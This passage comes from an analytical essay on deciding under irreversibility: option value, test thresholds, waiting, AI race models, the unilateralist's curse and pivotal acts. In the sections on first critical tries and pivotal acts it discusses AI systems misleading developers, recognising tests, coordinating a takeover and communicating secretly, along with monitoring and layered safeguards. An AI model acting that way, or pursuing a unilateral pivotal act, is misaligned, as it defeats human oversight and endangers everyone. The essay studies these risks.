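An official who assumed she would learn nothing by next year would value waiting at only 10 and would build at once. But next year she will build only if the dam is worth having, so waiting is worth half of 80, or 40. The option value is the difference, 30.

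Option value can't be negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore the new information and do what she would have done anyway. But waiting isn't always best. If building this year brought in an extra 50, building now would be worth 60, and the official should go ahead even though she could never undo it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected another economist who had confused option value with the total net benefit of leaving the land alone, which can be negative.

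Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in a 1994 book. Suppose a factory costs $1.5 million and would earn $200,000 this year. From next year, it will earn $300,000 a year forever if prices rise or $100,000 if they fall, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings an expected profit of $700,000 in today's money, but waiting a year and building only if prices have risen brings about $818,000. A project can therefore be profitable on average and still be worth postponing.

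Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that the two theories are formally equivalent. Their measures can still give different numbers. Dixit and Pindyck compare waiting with the best choice available if the decision were now or never, so they would put the option value of the dam at 20 instead of 30. The main point of both theories is that waiting has value only if one learns something in the meantime and hasn't yet committed when one learns it.

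Waiting can also close off choices. If a government delays pollution controls while it studies a lake, the fish may die out. Acting early also has irreversible costs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives the common example of investment in fishing fleets, which owners can't easily convert to other uses. The official therefore has to ask what each option, including doing nothing, would make impossible.

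### What a test is worth

In the example where success is worth 100, the default 50 and failure 0, one should act if p is above 50%. Now suppose that a test costing 5 would show for certain whether the plan will work. Someone who tests first will go ahead only if the plan is going to succeed, so testing is worth

100p + 50(1 − p) − 5

Acting at once is worth 100p, where p is the chance that the plan works. This is more than the value of testing first only if p is above 90%. If p is below 10%, the plan is too unlikely to work to justify even testing it. Testing first is best between these figures. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for testing patients work in the same way.

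A perfect test saves the loss, L, whenever the plan would have failed. If the test costs c, it is better than acting at once when (1 − p)L is greater than c. One should therefore skip the test and act only when p is above

1 − c/L

By the same reasoning, one should leave the plan alone without testing it when p is below c/G.

| Cost of a perfect test | Leave the plan alone below | Act without testing above |
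|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 98% |
| 5 | 10% | 90% |
| 15 | 30% | 70% |
| 25 | 50% | 50% |

Cheap tests are probably one reason why demanding high confidence seems so sensible. A manager who refuses to go ahead with an 80% chance of success may be right even though the break-even probability is 50%, because she could pay a little to find out first whether the strategy would fail. But if no test is available, or it would cost 25 or more, she no longer has this reason to wait and should go ahead.

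The severity of failure matters more when a test is available. If failure is worth −400 instead of 0, the break-even probability of success is 90% without a test. With a test that lowers the payoff by 5, acting at once is better than testing only if the probability of success is above about 99%.

Few tests are perfect. Suppose the test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the plan would work. Testing is then worth 35 + 50p, and acting at once is best when p is above 70%, instead of 90% with a perfect test. If the test is right only 60% of the time, it is never worth more than the 5 it costs. A test can also fail to be worth 5 because its errors all go one way. If it passes every good plan but also nine out of ten bad ones, testing first avoids only a tenth of the failures.

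A slow test has a similar effect. If a perfect test takes so long that success is worth only 90 by the time the test is finished, testing is worth 45 + 40p, and acting at once is best when p is above 75%. People who demand near-certainty from a slow or unreliable test give up value for confidence that the test can't provide.

Tests can also do harm. Castle Bravo was a test, and Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, writes that its fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. If a test could cause the disaster it is supposed to rule out, anyone deciding whether to run it has to weigh that risk.

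### When to stop waiting

A patient with an AVM might do better to wait until surgery becomes safer, but the AVM could bleed in the meantime. To find the best time to act, suppose that the plan has a probability r of ending in disaster, and that research reduces r by a proportion g each year. During each year of waiting, there is a probability h, called the **hazard rate**, that some other disaster happens. Assume also that success would remove that danger and that only survival matters.

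Waiting a little longer makes the plan safer, at a rate of gr a year. But there is also a chance that the other disaster comes first, which costs h(1 − r) a year, because the plan would have had a 1 − r chance of working. One should keep waiting as long as

gr > h(1 − r)

Moving the terms with r to one side gives r(g + h) > h, so the time to act is when the risk has fallen to

r = h / (g + h)

The table shows the results if research reduces the risk by 10% a year.

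| Hazard per year | Risk at which to act | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 2.5% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |

People who can act next year instead don't have to accept a bad gamble today. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, they should wait for 99% confidence of success. Comparing the plan only with never attempting it ignores the option to wait, and gives a break-even probability of zero, so that any gamble seems worth taking. This is because a constant hazard, however small, eventually kills everyone, which makes never attempting the plan no better than failing.

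That can take a long time. If the risk starts at 50%, getting it down to 1% takes about 39 years. If the other disaster has a hazard of 2.5% a year, waiting until the risk falls to 20% takes about nine years, and there is a one in five chance that the disaster happens first. The overall chance of survival is about 64%, which is poor but better than the 50% from acting at once.

The same model applies to the timing of a superintelligence launch, assuming that a system under human control would protect humanity from every other danger and one out of control would kill everyone. If launching becomes 10% safer each year and other causes have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, humanity should accept a risk of about 1% from launching. Attempts that only fail to produce superintelligence don't change the answer, as long as the losses from them are small.

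A government that cares mostly about its own survival might accept much more risk. If it thinks it has a 2.5% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and that superintelligence would protect it, it would launch at a risk of 20%. A safety technique could also encourage such a government to launch sooner. Economists call this risk compensation, as when people drive faster because they are wearing seat belts. *Notes on risk compensation* analyses the effect using AI as its example, but does not settle whether the effect is large or small for AI.

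In the simplest version of the model, the technique does no harm. If it cuts the risk from 25% to 15%, the government launches immediately at 15% instead of waiting about two years and launching at 20%. The technique could do harm if those two years would have allowed something better, such as a treaty that prevented the launch until the risk was 1%.

The answer depends heavily on g, and nobody has measured g for superintelligence. If research reduces the risk by only 2% a year, a hazard of 0.1% justifies acting at 95% confidence instead of 99%. If nobody is learning anything, g is zero and there is no reason to wait. The model also assumes that cutting the risk from 2% to 1% takes no longer than cutting it from 40% to 20%. If researchers fix the easy problems first, g will fall over time, and they should stop waiting earlier than the table suggests.

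Other assumptions bias the answer in known directions. If superintelligence removed only some of the other dangers, launching it would protect people less, which would favour waiting longer. Counting deaths from disease during the wait would favour launching sooner.

### Plans that nobody can rehearse

Some plans can't be tested under the conditions that matter. This makes it harder to raise their chance of success to the required level and harder to know whether they have reached it, but the required level stays the same.

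*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares building superintelligence to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs. NASA's Viking 1 lander had been on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software in November 1982 to protect its battery. They had made the software replaceable so that they could fix mistakes, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

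NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers understood the physics and could put the probe in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce eleven months of zero gravity on Earth.

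Yudkowsky accepts that NASA learned a great deal from tests and earlier probes, but he argues that it didn't learn enough and that developers of superintelligence are in a worse position. People can safely experiment only on AI systems that can't kill everyone, so the first system that can will differ from all those they have studied. It may also know that it is different. Yudkowsky compares such testing to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether he can be trusted with a billion, a test that a patient thief would pass by repaying the loan.

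He also argues that a project can have only one chance even if many mistakes along the way are harmless. A shoe company can redesign a bad shoe, but if it runs out of money, it goes out of business. France could lose individual battles in 1940 without losing the war, but once Germany had conquered the country, the French couldn't go back and extend the Maginot Line, their chain of border forts.

The comparison with space probes is less discouraging than Yudkowsky suggests. Viking 1 was the first American spacecraft to land on Mars, and it worked for six years before the update that ended its mission. Examples of failure show that good engineers can fail at a first attempt, but they don't show how often this happens.

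In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that having one chance is frightening only when failure is reasonably likely. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a first critical try, because if the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker won't get to learn from the mistake. But hardly anyone should worry about this, because poison is so unlikely.

Carlsmith mostly uses "first critical try" to mean the first time that AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do. Developers may not notice when this point arrives, and passing it safely doesn't guarantee safety afterward, because later systems could be more powerful.

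He thinks people should try to prevent any single AI system from ever being in this position, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. This may require other AI systems, which could take over together if they coordinated. Preventing them from communicating secretly would help, but even without coordinating, many systems might seize power around the same time, perhaps because a war had made everyone vulnerable. If they did so months apart, people would have a better chance of dealing with each one before the next.

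Developers might catch an AI system in a failed attempt to take over and learn from what led to it. Carlsmith considers it a central question whether people can learn enough about AI systems' motives when the stakes are lower. That may not be possible if the systems are actively trying to mislead them.

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay also described this as a quantitative disagreement. One thinks work on weaker systems could substantially reduce the chance of catastrophe, and complains that Yudkowsky seldom addresses the most plausible reasons for thinking so. Doubt about how much of what is learned from weaker systems applies to dangerous ones limits p, just as model error does. More tests of the same kind won't raise that limit, but evidence about whether the lessons carry over might.

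Another commenter, from the AI Futures Project, suggests two ways of making a first critical try less dangerous. Developers can make it less of a first try by running realistic tests in very similar conditions, provided they can keep the system from recognising them as tests. They can also make it less critical by using monitoring and several layers of protection, so that a failure would be survivable. He expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. As with the climber and her fourteen mountains, the chance of succeeding every time could be low even if each try is likely to succeed.

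### Stages and ways back

If one can learn only by acting, waiting achieves nothing. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of an oil company that doesn't know whether there is enough oil under the seabed to be worth extracting. It has to drill to find out, which strengthens the case for some early development. But a few exploratory wells may be enough, so this isn't an argument for building the whole oilfield. They also think people often exaggerate how much they need to act to learn. Biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without cutting down the forest.

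Early work on option value often treated development as all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) argues that some of that work's conclusions have to change when development can be partial. A small first step can then be better than either waiting or going ahead in full.

Suppose a railway wants to replace all its signals. As before, success is worth 100, the present system 50 and failure 0. The new system has a 40% chance of working, so replacing everything at once is worth only 40 and the railway should leave the old signals in place. But it could try the new system on one line first. There is a 50% chance that this trial goes well, in which case the full system has an 80% chance of working. If the trial goes badly, the railway can restore the old signals at a cost of 6. The staged plan is worth

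0.5 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × (50 − 6) = 62

Staging leaves the chance of complete success at 40% but lowers the chance of complete failure from 60% to 10%. The plan is now worthwhile because less is lost when it fails.

The staged plan works only if the railway can go back to the old signals after a failed trial. Suppose that by the end of the trial it has dismissed the engineers who understood them, so that a failed trial leaves it with something worth 15 instead of 44. The staged plan is then worth 47.5, and the railway would have done better not to start. If the managers carry on after a failed trial because they have spent so much, and the full system then fails, the plan is worth only 40, the same as replacing everything at once.

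Managers can guard against this with an exit rule, which sets in advance what result would make them stop, when they will check for it, and who will decide. For the railway, the rule might be to bring back the old signals if the trial line has more than two signal failures a month. The decision is best left to someone whose career doesn't depend on the new system. Otherwise the manager in charge may be in the same position as the president who would lose office for ending a failing war.

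The exit rule also has to take effect while stopping is still possible. One person discussing Yudkowsky's essay points out that at some stage humans might be unable to halt an AI system's growth even if they tried. A rule that requires clear evidence of a takeover could take effect too late, so the rule would have to be based on weaker signs, even though some would be false alarms.

The commenter from the AI Futures Project describes several war games the group ran, in which players acted out a race to build superintelligence. Those representing advanced AI systems warned their companies' chief executives that they couldn't reliably make the next generation safe, and asked for a delay. The chief executives refused because a delay would let their rivals get ahead. These were only games, but they show how a company could proceed in stages, receive the warning it was waiting for, and carry on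 anyway.

### Keeping regulatory options open

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply the idea of option value to governments. They see a real possibility that AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what the right regulations would be, but a government that waits until the danger is obvious to start hiring experts and collecting information will be too late. They therefore recommend that governments avoid strict rules for now and prepare to regulate well if they need to.

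Their proposals include requiring AI companies to report on their most capable models, protecting employees who warn the government of serious risks, paying for independent safety testing, and helping companies stop foreign governments from stealing their models. Theft would remove the important option of delaying a dangerous model's release, because somebody else would already have it.

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. The claim is most convincing for reporting. The US government proposed and later abandoned a rule that, they say, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Their description leaves out the work of preparing the information, such as the results of safety evaluations, but the companies didn't object to the basic idea. Hiring more government experts costs the companies nothing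 directly, though it costs taxpayers money.

The claim is weaker for other measures. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are more burdensome than reports, that publishing information can expose trade secrets, and that badly written protections for whistleblowers could help employees take those secrets with them. They reply that good design would keep these problems small. That is plausible, but it depends on good design by a government that doesn't yet have much expertise.

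They also argue that governments should be willing to spend almost any amount to keep their options open, even on a measure with a 95% chance of being useless. A programme that costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of doing any good breaks even if it is worth $20 billion when it works. If a good transition to advanced AI is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, the programme would reach that value by making a good transition 0.02 percentage points more likely when it works, which many programmes might do.

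But a small chance of benefit justifies the cost only if a similar chance of harm doesn't offset it. If the programme were just as likely to reduce the chance of a good transition by the same amount, its expected benefit would be zero. Winter and Bullock restrict their argument to measures that seem likely to help overall, but the argument is weaker when they extend it to political effort. A legislature that spends a year passing one AI law may not pass another, so the benefit of a measure has to be weighed against the benefit of whatever it displaces.

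An option to regulate later is also worth little if the government can't use it. Winter and Bullock note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They argue that Congress would therefore have been unlikely to reverse a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, or to pass substantial federal rules in its place. The ban was proposed in 2025, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. But the same difficulty also counts against waiting to regulate, because if Congress needs years to respond to new evidence, it may have to act before the evidence is clear.

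One solution is to pass rules now that take effect only if a specific condition is met, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of ability. These resemble exit rules, and choosing the condition is hard. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on another whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock therefore want regulators to be able to update such definitions. But regulators could also use that power to relax a condition they find inconvenient, so some of the flexibility weakens the commitment.

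Giving the government more power isn't always a gain, either. Broader emergency powers might be useful if people were losing control of an AI system, but Winter and Bullock deliberately leave them out because a government could use them to punish its opponents or entrench itself. They prefer measures that help a government protect its citizens without making it much better at threatening them. Safety testing fits that description well, but the power to seize an AI company does not, even if it would be useful in an emergency.

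## How rivals and unilateral actors change the threshold

A government that waits for better evidence may find that another country has acted in the meantime. The default includes what the other country would do, so a rival can lower the chance of success needed to justify a plan, even if the plan itself stays the same.

Suppose success is worth 100 to a country and failure is worth 0. If nobody attempts the plan, the country has a quiet default worth 60, so it needs a 60% chance of success. But suppose a rival will attempt the plan if the country holds back, and has a 50% chance of success. The rival's success would be worth only 20 to the country, which would have to live under the rival's dominance. The rival's failure would be worth 0, the same as the country's own. The default is now worth

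0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10

The country therefore needs only a 10% chance of success to justify going first.

Let q be the rival's chance of success and R the value of that success to the country. If failure is equally bad no matter who causes it, the break-even probability is

p* = q(R − F) / (S − F)

A worse failure still raises this threshold. If F falls from 0 to −400, the threshold rises from 60% to 92% without a rival, and from 10% to 42% with one. But with the rival it always stays below 50%, the rival's own chance of success, because the country prefers its own success to the rival's. A country that thinks its attempt is at least as likely to work as the rival's will therefore conclude that it should go first, no matter how bad failure would be.

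This depends on whether the rival acts. If the chance that it will is t, the default is worth 60 − 50t. A country with a 50% chance of success should go first if it thinks t is above 20%, so a moderate suspicion is enough. The rival may be making the same calculation about the country.

The threshold also depends on whether the first attempt decides the outcome. Suppose that if both sides try, each is equally likely to be first. The table shows the country's expected outcome when an attempt by either side has a 50% chance of success.

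| | Rival holds back | Rival tries |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 60 | 10 |
| Country tries | 50 | 30 |

The country should do whatever it expects the rival to do. Both would be better off if both held back, and neither would have a reason to break an agreement it trusted. But if either side's attempt has a 70% chance of success, trying alone is worth 70, more than the 60 each country gets when both hold back. Trying is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries try and end up with 42 each.

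### A race in which the catastrophe cancels out

Two models from May 2026 lead to opposite conclusions about whether fear of a catastrophe can stop a race to build advanced AI. The more pessimistic one, David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), has two identical players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any cognitive task that people can. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower.

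AGI is worth V if it is safe, and the probability of that is π. The follower gets a share k of its value, which Tan expects to be close to zero because the leader would dominate every field. Deploying AGI costs the leader I. If the AGI is unsafe, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The leader can expect

(1 − k)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower can expect

kπV − (1 − π)D

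The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. When k is zero, leading is better if V is greater than I/π.

Suppose V is 50, I is 10, D is 200 and π is 80%. Leading is worth 40 − 40 − 10, or −10, while following is worth −40, so a player would rather lead even though it expects a loss. If D rises to 1,000, leading is worth −170 and following −200, so leading is still better by 30.

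| Cost of the catastrophe to each player | Value of AGI above which leading beats following | Value above which the leader expects a net benefit | Value above which the two together expect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the second and third columns the "suicide region". In this region, AGI is valuable enough to make players race but not valuable enough to justify the risk, even for a player who considers only their own interests. A worse catastrophe enlarges the region because it raises the value needed to justify deployment but not the value at which the race begins.

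He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first survives. The damage from a nuclear war then counts only against striking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, holding back doesn't protect a side from the other side's mistake.

The cancelling works only if both players' systems are equally likely to be safe. If one player thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe, leading has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals D times the difference in the probability of safety. In the example, a player that rates its own AGI 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 75% has a premium of 10. This equals the cost of deployment, so the player would lead even if AGI were worth nothing to it. A player that fears catastrophe more has a larger premium, and so more reason to rush. Tan sees this reasoning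 in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified building advanced AI partly by pointing to the shortcomings of others who would build it.

The premium can also be negative, though Tan doesn't develop this. If the player thinks its rival's AGI is 85% likely to be safe, it should lead only when V is above 25, or above 75 if D is 1,000. The risk of a shared catastrophe can therefore deter a player from leading if it believes its rival is more careful.

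One of the two remedies Tan proposes is private liability, under which whoever deploys AGI puts up money beforehand and loses it if the system is unsafe. Only the leader bears this cost, so it doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that the liability has to be twice D (400 in the example) before the leader will wait as long as someone who cared about both players would want.

He admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and that nobody would be around to collect after an extinction. He therefore suggests that a developer lose the money for deploying AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. This fine could be smaller than his figure of twice D, which was for a payment due only if the AGI proved unsafe. In the example, a guaranteed fine of 80 would deter as much as a 20% chance of losing 400. A developer could more easily afford the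 smaller fine, but the scheme would depend on the certificate being reliable.

The other remedy is to share the value of AGI. If the players agree that the follower will get half, neither has a reason to hurry. In the example, a 44% share would be enough. Such an agreement is hard to enforce, though, because the follower gets its share only after the leader has won. If AGI gives the leader the total dominance that Tan assumes, the leader could refuse to hand over the share, and a follower who foresees this will race anyway.

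Tan also doubts that a smaller AI disaster would serve as a warning, since it would mostly convince people that D is large, and D cancels out. It might also lower their estimate of π, the probability that AGI is safe, which does matter in his model. If π fell from 80% to 40%, the value of V above which leading beats following would rise from 12.5 to 25. V is 50 in the example, so the rivals would still race.

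### A race that self-interest can stop

The other model comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, which argues that states could choose a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. Each of two states either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. C is the harm a catastrophe does to each state.

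A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has none. Racing increases a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on how uncertain the technology is. If the states are equally capable and that uncertainty is low, a state that races against one that pauses has about an 82% chance of winning.

Suppose also that the winner takes everything. If both states pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer can expect

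0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does, which Roussel and colleagues call "preemption". If C is between 1.6 and about 8.9, each state prefers to do what the other does. They call this "trust", and it has the same structure as the table of payoffs above. If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call "safe harmony".

The fourth world, "subversion", requires one state to be ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard will race whatever the frontrunner does, while the frontrunner will pause rather than add to the danger.

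For two equally capable states, pausing becomes easier when winning matters less or the outcome of the race is harder to predict.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Technological uncertainty | Race whatever the rival does if C is below | Pause whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | Moderate (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | Low (0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The 15% is the least well-supported number in the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. But the number should represent the *extra* risk from racing instead of pausing, which can't be inferred from general worry about AI. If racing adds only a 5% risk and gives a correspondingly smaller boost, two equally capable states with everything at stake will race unless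 C is above about 2.9.

The extinction of a state's whole population would presumably cost it more than three times what a safe win would bring, so C could easily be high enough. But leaders' decisions depend on what they believe C is. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. (Two of the group work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.) This evidence shows growing concern, but leaders can be concerned and still put winning first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

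### Why the two models disagree

The disagreement is mostly about what happens when a player holds back. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that if one player doesn't deploy AGI, the other will, at the same level of safety. Each player would prefer that nobody deployed it, but neither can prevent it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states can pause, and if they do, no catastrophe happens.

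In their model, a state that pauses against an equally capable racer also has about an 18% chance of reaching superintelligence first and doing so safely, which is odd for a policy they describe as pausing completely. If that chance were zero, pausing against a racer would be worth −0.15C and racing against it would be worth 0.425 − 0.15C. C would cancel out, as it does for Tan, and a state would always race against a racer.

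A joint pause could survive this change, because a state would still do better by keeping to it whenever C was above about 2.3. "Safe harmony" would disappear, since fear alone could no longer stop a state whose rival was determined to race. The models therefore imply the same response to a rival who can't be stopped, and the remaining dispute is whether rivals can stop together and check that the other has done so. Tan mentions a model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND in which cooperation is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the benefit of being first, and says that it describes the choice before a race begins.

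Tan expects monitoring between rivals to calm a race while both are years from AGI, because each can see that it has time. But near the end, a player that sees its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system, so monitoring isn't enough by itself.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could work together on safety research even if they agreed on nothing else. This might help by raising each country's rival-adjusted threshold. With F at −400 and R at 20, if the rival's chance of success rises from 50% to 80%, the country's own threshold rises from 42% to 67%. Making a rival's system safer therefore gives a country a reason to let the rival go first, or at least to be less afraid of waiting.

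### The unilateralist's curse

So far there have been only two players, each looking after itself. Adding more can cause trouble even if they all want what is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes several altruistic people who can each take an action that would affect the whole group. If each relies on her own judgement, the action will happen more often than is best.

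Suppose five laboratories could each release the design of a dangerous virus, and releasing it would in fact do more harm than good. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the release worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41

If each of twenty laboratories independently has a 10% chance of making a particular mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 88%. To keep the overall risk at 10% with five laboratories, each could have only about a 2% chance of making it. But mistakes are often not independent. If all five relied on the same study, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the overall risk would stay at 10%.

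*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less. The unilateralist's curse also resembles the optimizer's curse. Tan presents his saviour premium as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but they are different problems, because the unilateralist's curse can arise from honest random mistakes alone, without anyone thinking she is more competent than the others.

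The threshold also depends on who can stop the others from acting. If any one of five people can veto a good plan, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the group will block it 41% of the time, so each member should be slower to rely on their own objections.

The published version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), recommends a principle that would discourage people from acting alone. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist’s curse* lists ways to do this, such as talking to the others first, deciding as a group or deferring to their beliefs. Voting works very well if mistakes are independent. If five laboratories each had a 10% chance of error, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

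People can also allow for the curse without consulting anyone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that a person's decision matters only if nobody else acts. If the other four laboratories would have released the design if they thought it worthwhile, and none of them did, then they all thought it harmful. The fifth should then put the chance that the release is good at about one in 730, assuming good and bad seemed equally likely beforehand.

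But if every laboratory reasons like this, none will release the design, whatever it believes. Their inaction then gives no evidence of what they believe, so the fifth laboratory again has only its own judgement to rely on. The laboratories can avoid this if each one that favours release goes ahead only some of the time. With fifteen laboratories whose judgements are each 75% accurate, the right frequency is about 15%.

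| How fifteen laboratories decide | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgement | 99% |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% |
| Majority vote | 2% |

Talking to one another helps far more than careful reasoning does. A drawback of allowing for the others' silence is that a beneficial release would fail to happen about 18% of the time.

Conformity has its own dangers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* reports that Bostrom and his coauthors concede their principle of conformity does poorly when they test it against history. This is unsurprising, since many reforms began with someone who acted against the prevailing view. A scientist shouldn't need the approval of colleagues who prefer to keep quiet to expose a faked drug trial. The principle is most persuasive when the action is irreversible and the others have had a fair chance to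 consider the same evidence and have no private interest in stopping it.

A norm of deference also restrains only those who accept it. Rendall and colleagues fear that the least cautious developer of superintelligence will decide the outcome for everyone. Even if all the others waited for agreement, they would change only who builds it first.

### Acting alone to end the race

Some people have concluded that the first developer to build a safe and very powerful AI system should use it to stop everyone else. They call this a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safe one. They argue that a careful developer who leaves other projects running gains only a little time, because one of them will eventually build something that kills everyone.

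Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes and partly endorses a passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky says that nobody has found an action weak enough to be safe yet powerful enough to prevent others from building dangerous AI. Using AI to improve public debate, for instance, would be harmless but wouldn't stop a reckless laboratory six months later. His deliberately blunt example of an action that would stop it is destroying the world's AI chips.

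Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agrees that any such action would be dangerous and concludes that no single group should attempt one. He argues that a developer with surprising new capabilities wouldn't have to stop the others itself. It could demonstrate those capabilities to governments and other outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they could then regulate AI with far more legitimacy. He accepts that humanity should have some way to shut down an out-of-control AI system, but he doesn't think AI companies should hold that power.

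He also argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. If other companies learn that a laboratory intends to disable them, they will be frightened and try to build powerful AI first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to break the law and violate national borders for the greater good, and its managers might wonder what those people would do if they came to disagree with the company.

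Preparing for a risky strategy can lower the threshold for carrying it out, because rivals' reactions can make the alternative worse. Suppose humanity has a 40% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence by default. A successful pivotal act would raise this to 90%, and a failed one would lower it to 10%. The break-even probability of success is 30/80, or about 38%, so a laboratory with a 30% chance of success should not attempt the act. But if it prepares anyway and its rivals find out, the resulting race might lower the default to 30%, and the break-even probability would fall to 25%. The laboratory could then correctly argue that going ahead is better than stopping, even though humanity's chance of survival would be only 34%, compared with 40% before the preparations began. People should therefore judge a plan that could worsen the default against the situation before anyone starts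 preparing.

Critch prefers what he calls a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each carry out part of the change. His example is a worldwide network that detects AI systems running out of control and shuts down their hardware. In a reply under the essay, Yudkowsky asks who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He thinks the proposal sounds less frightening than his own only because it is vague. Other commenters add that such a complicated system would be open to hacking, and that a false alarm could lead to an attack on hardware in another country.

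These objections show that the alternative Critch gives as an example isn't harmless, and he doesn't claim that humanity will succeed with one like it. His proposal still has the advantage that it can partly succeed without making things worse. If half of the countries secured their networks and then lost interest, the world would be somewhat safer than before. But if a pivotal act disabled only half of a laboratory's rivals, the rest would have strong reasons to hurry and to retaliate.

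The strongest argument for Yudkowsky's side is that there may be too little time. Governments might need years to agree on a shared process, and if a reckless developer is six months behind the careful one, governments won't have that long. Someone who relies on this argument has to be right that the gap is short, that outsiders would not act on clear evidence, and that the AI system is safe enough for the purpose. Several laboratories could make these judgements separately, and the one that acted would probably be the most overconfident.

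### A national project to win the race

A government could try to win the AI race with more resources and more legitimacy than a company. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a commanding lead in AI, so that it could devote part of the lead to safety and use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. A large lead would make it possible to slow down, which a developer that is only just ahead can't do without risking being overtaken.

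According to Barnett and Scher, such a project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome technical limits, keep control of its AI systems, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from using that advantage to seize power at home. If each of these had a 90% chance of success given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole project would have a 48% chance.

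With the values from the start of this section, 48% is far more than the country needs if a rival will otherwise try, but too little if nobody will. The project is worthwhile if the rival is more than about 24% likely to try, so advocates need good evidence about the rival. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't appear to be racing toward superintelligence, at least in public, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. They warn that talk of a race could cause China to start one. A national project would be much more provocative than talk.

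The lead may also be hard to use. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so a government might not know whether it was two years ahead or two months. It would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. They also say that China might attack before the project was finished, and that Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how the United States would then persuade or force China to accept its rules.

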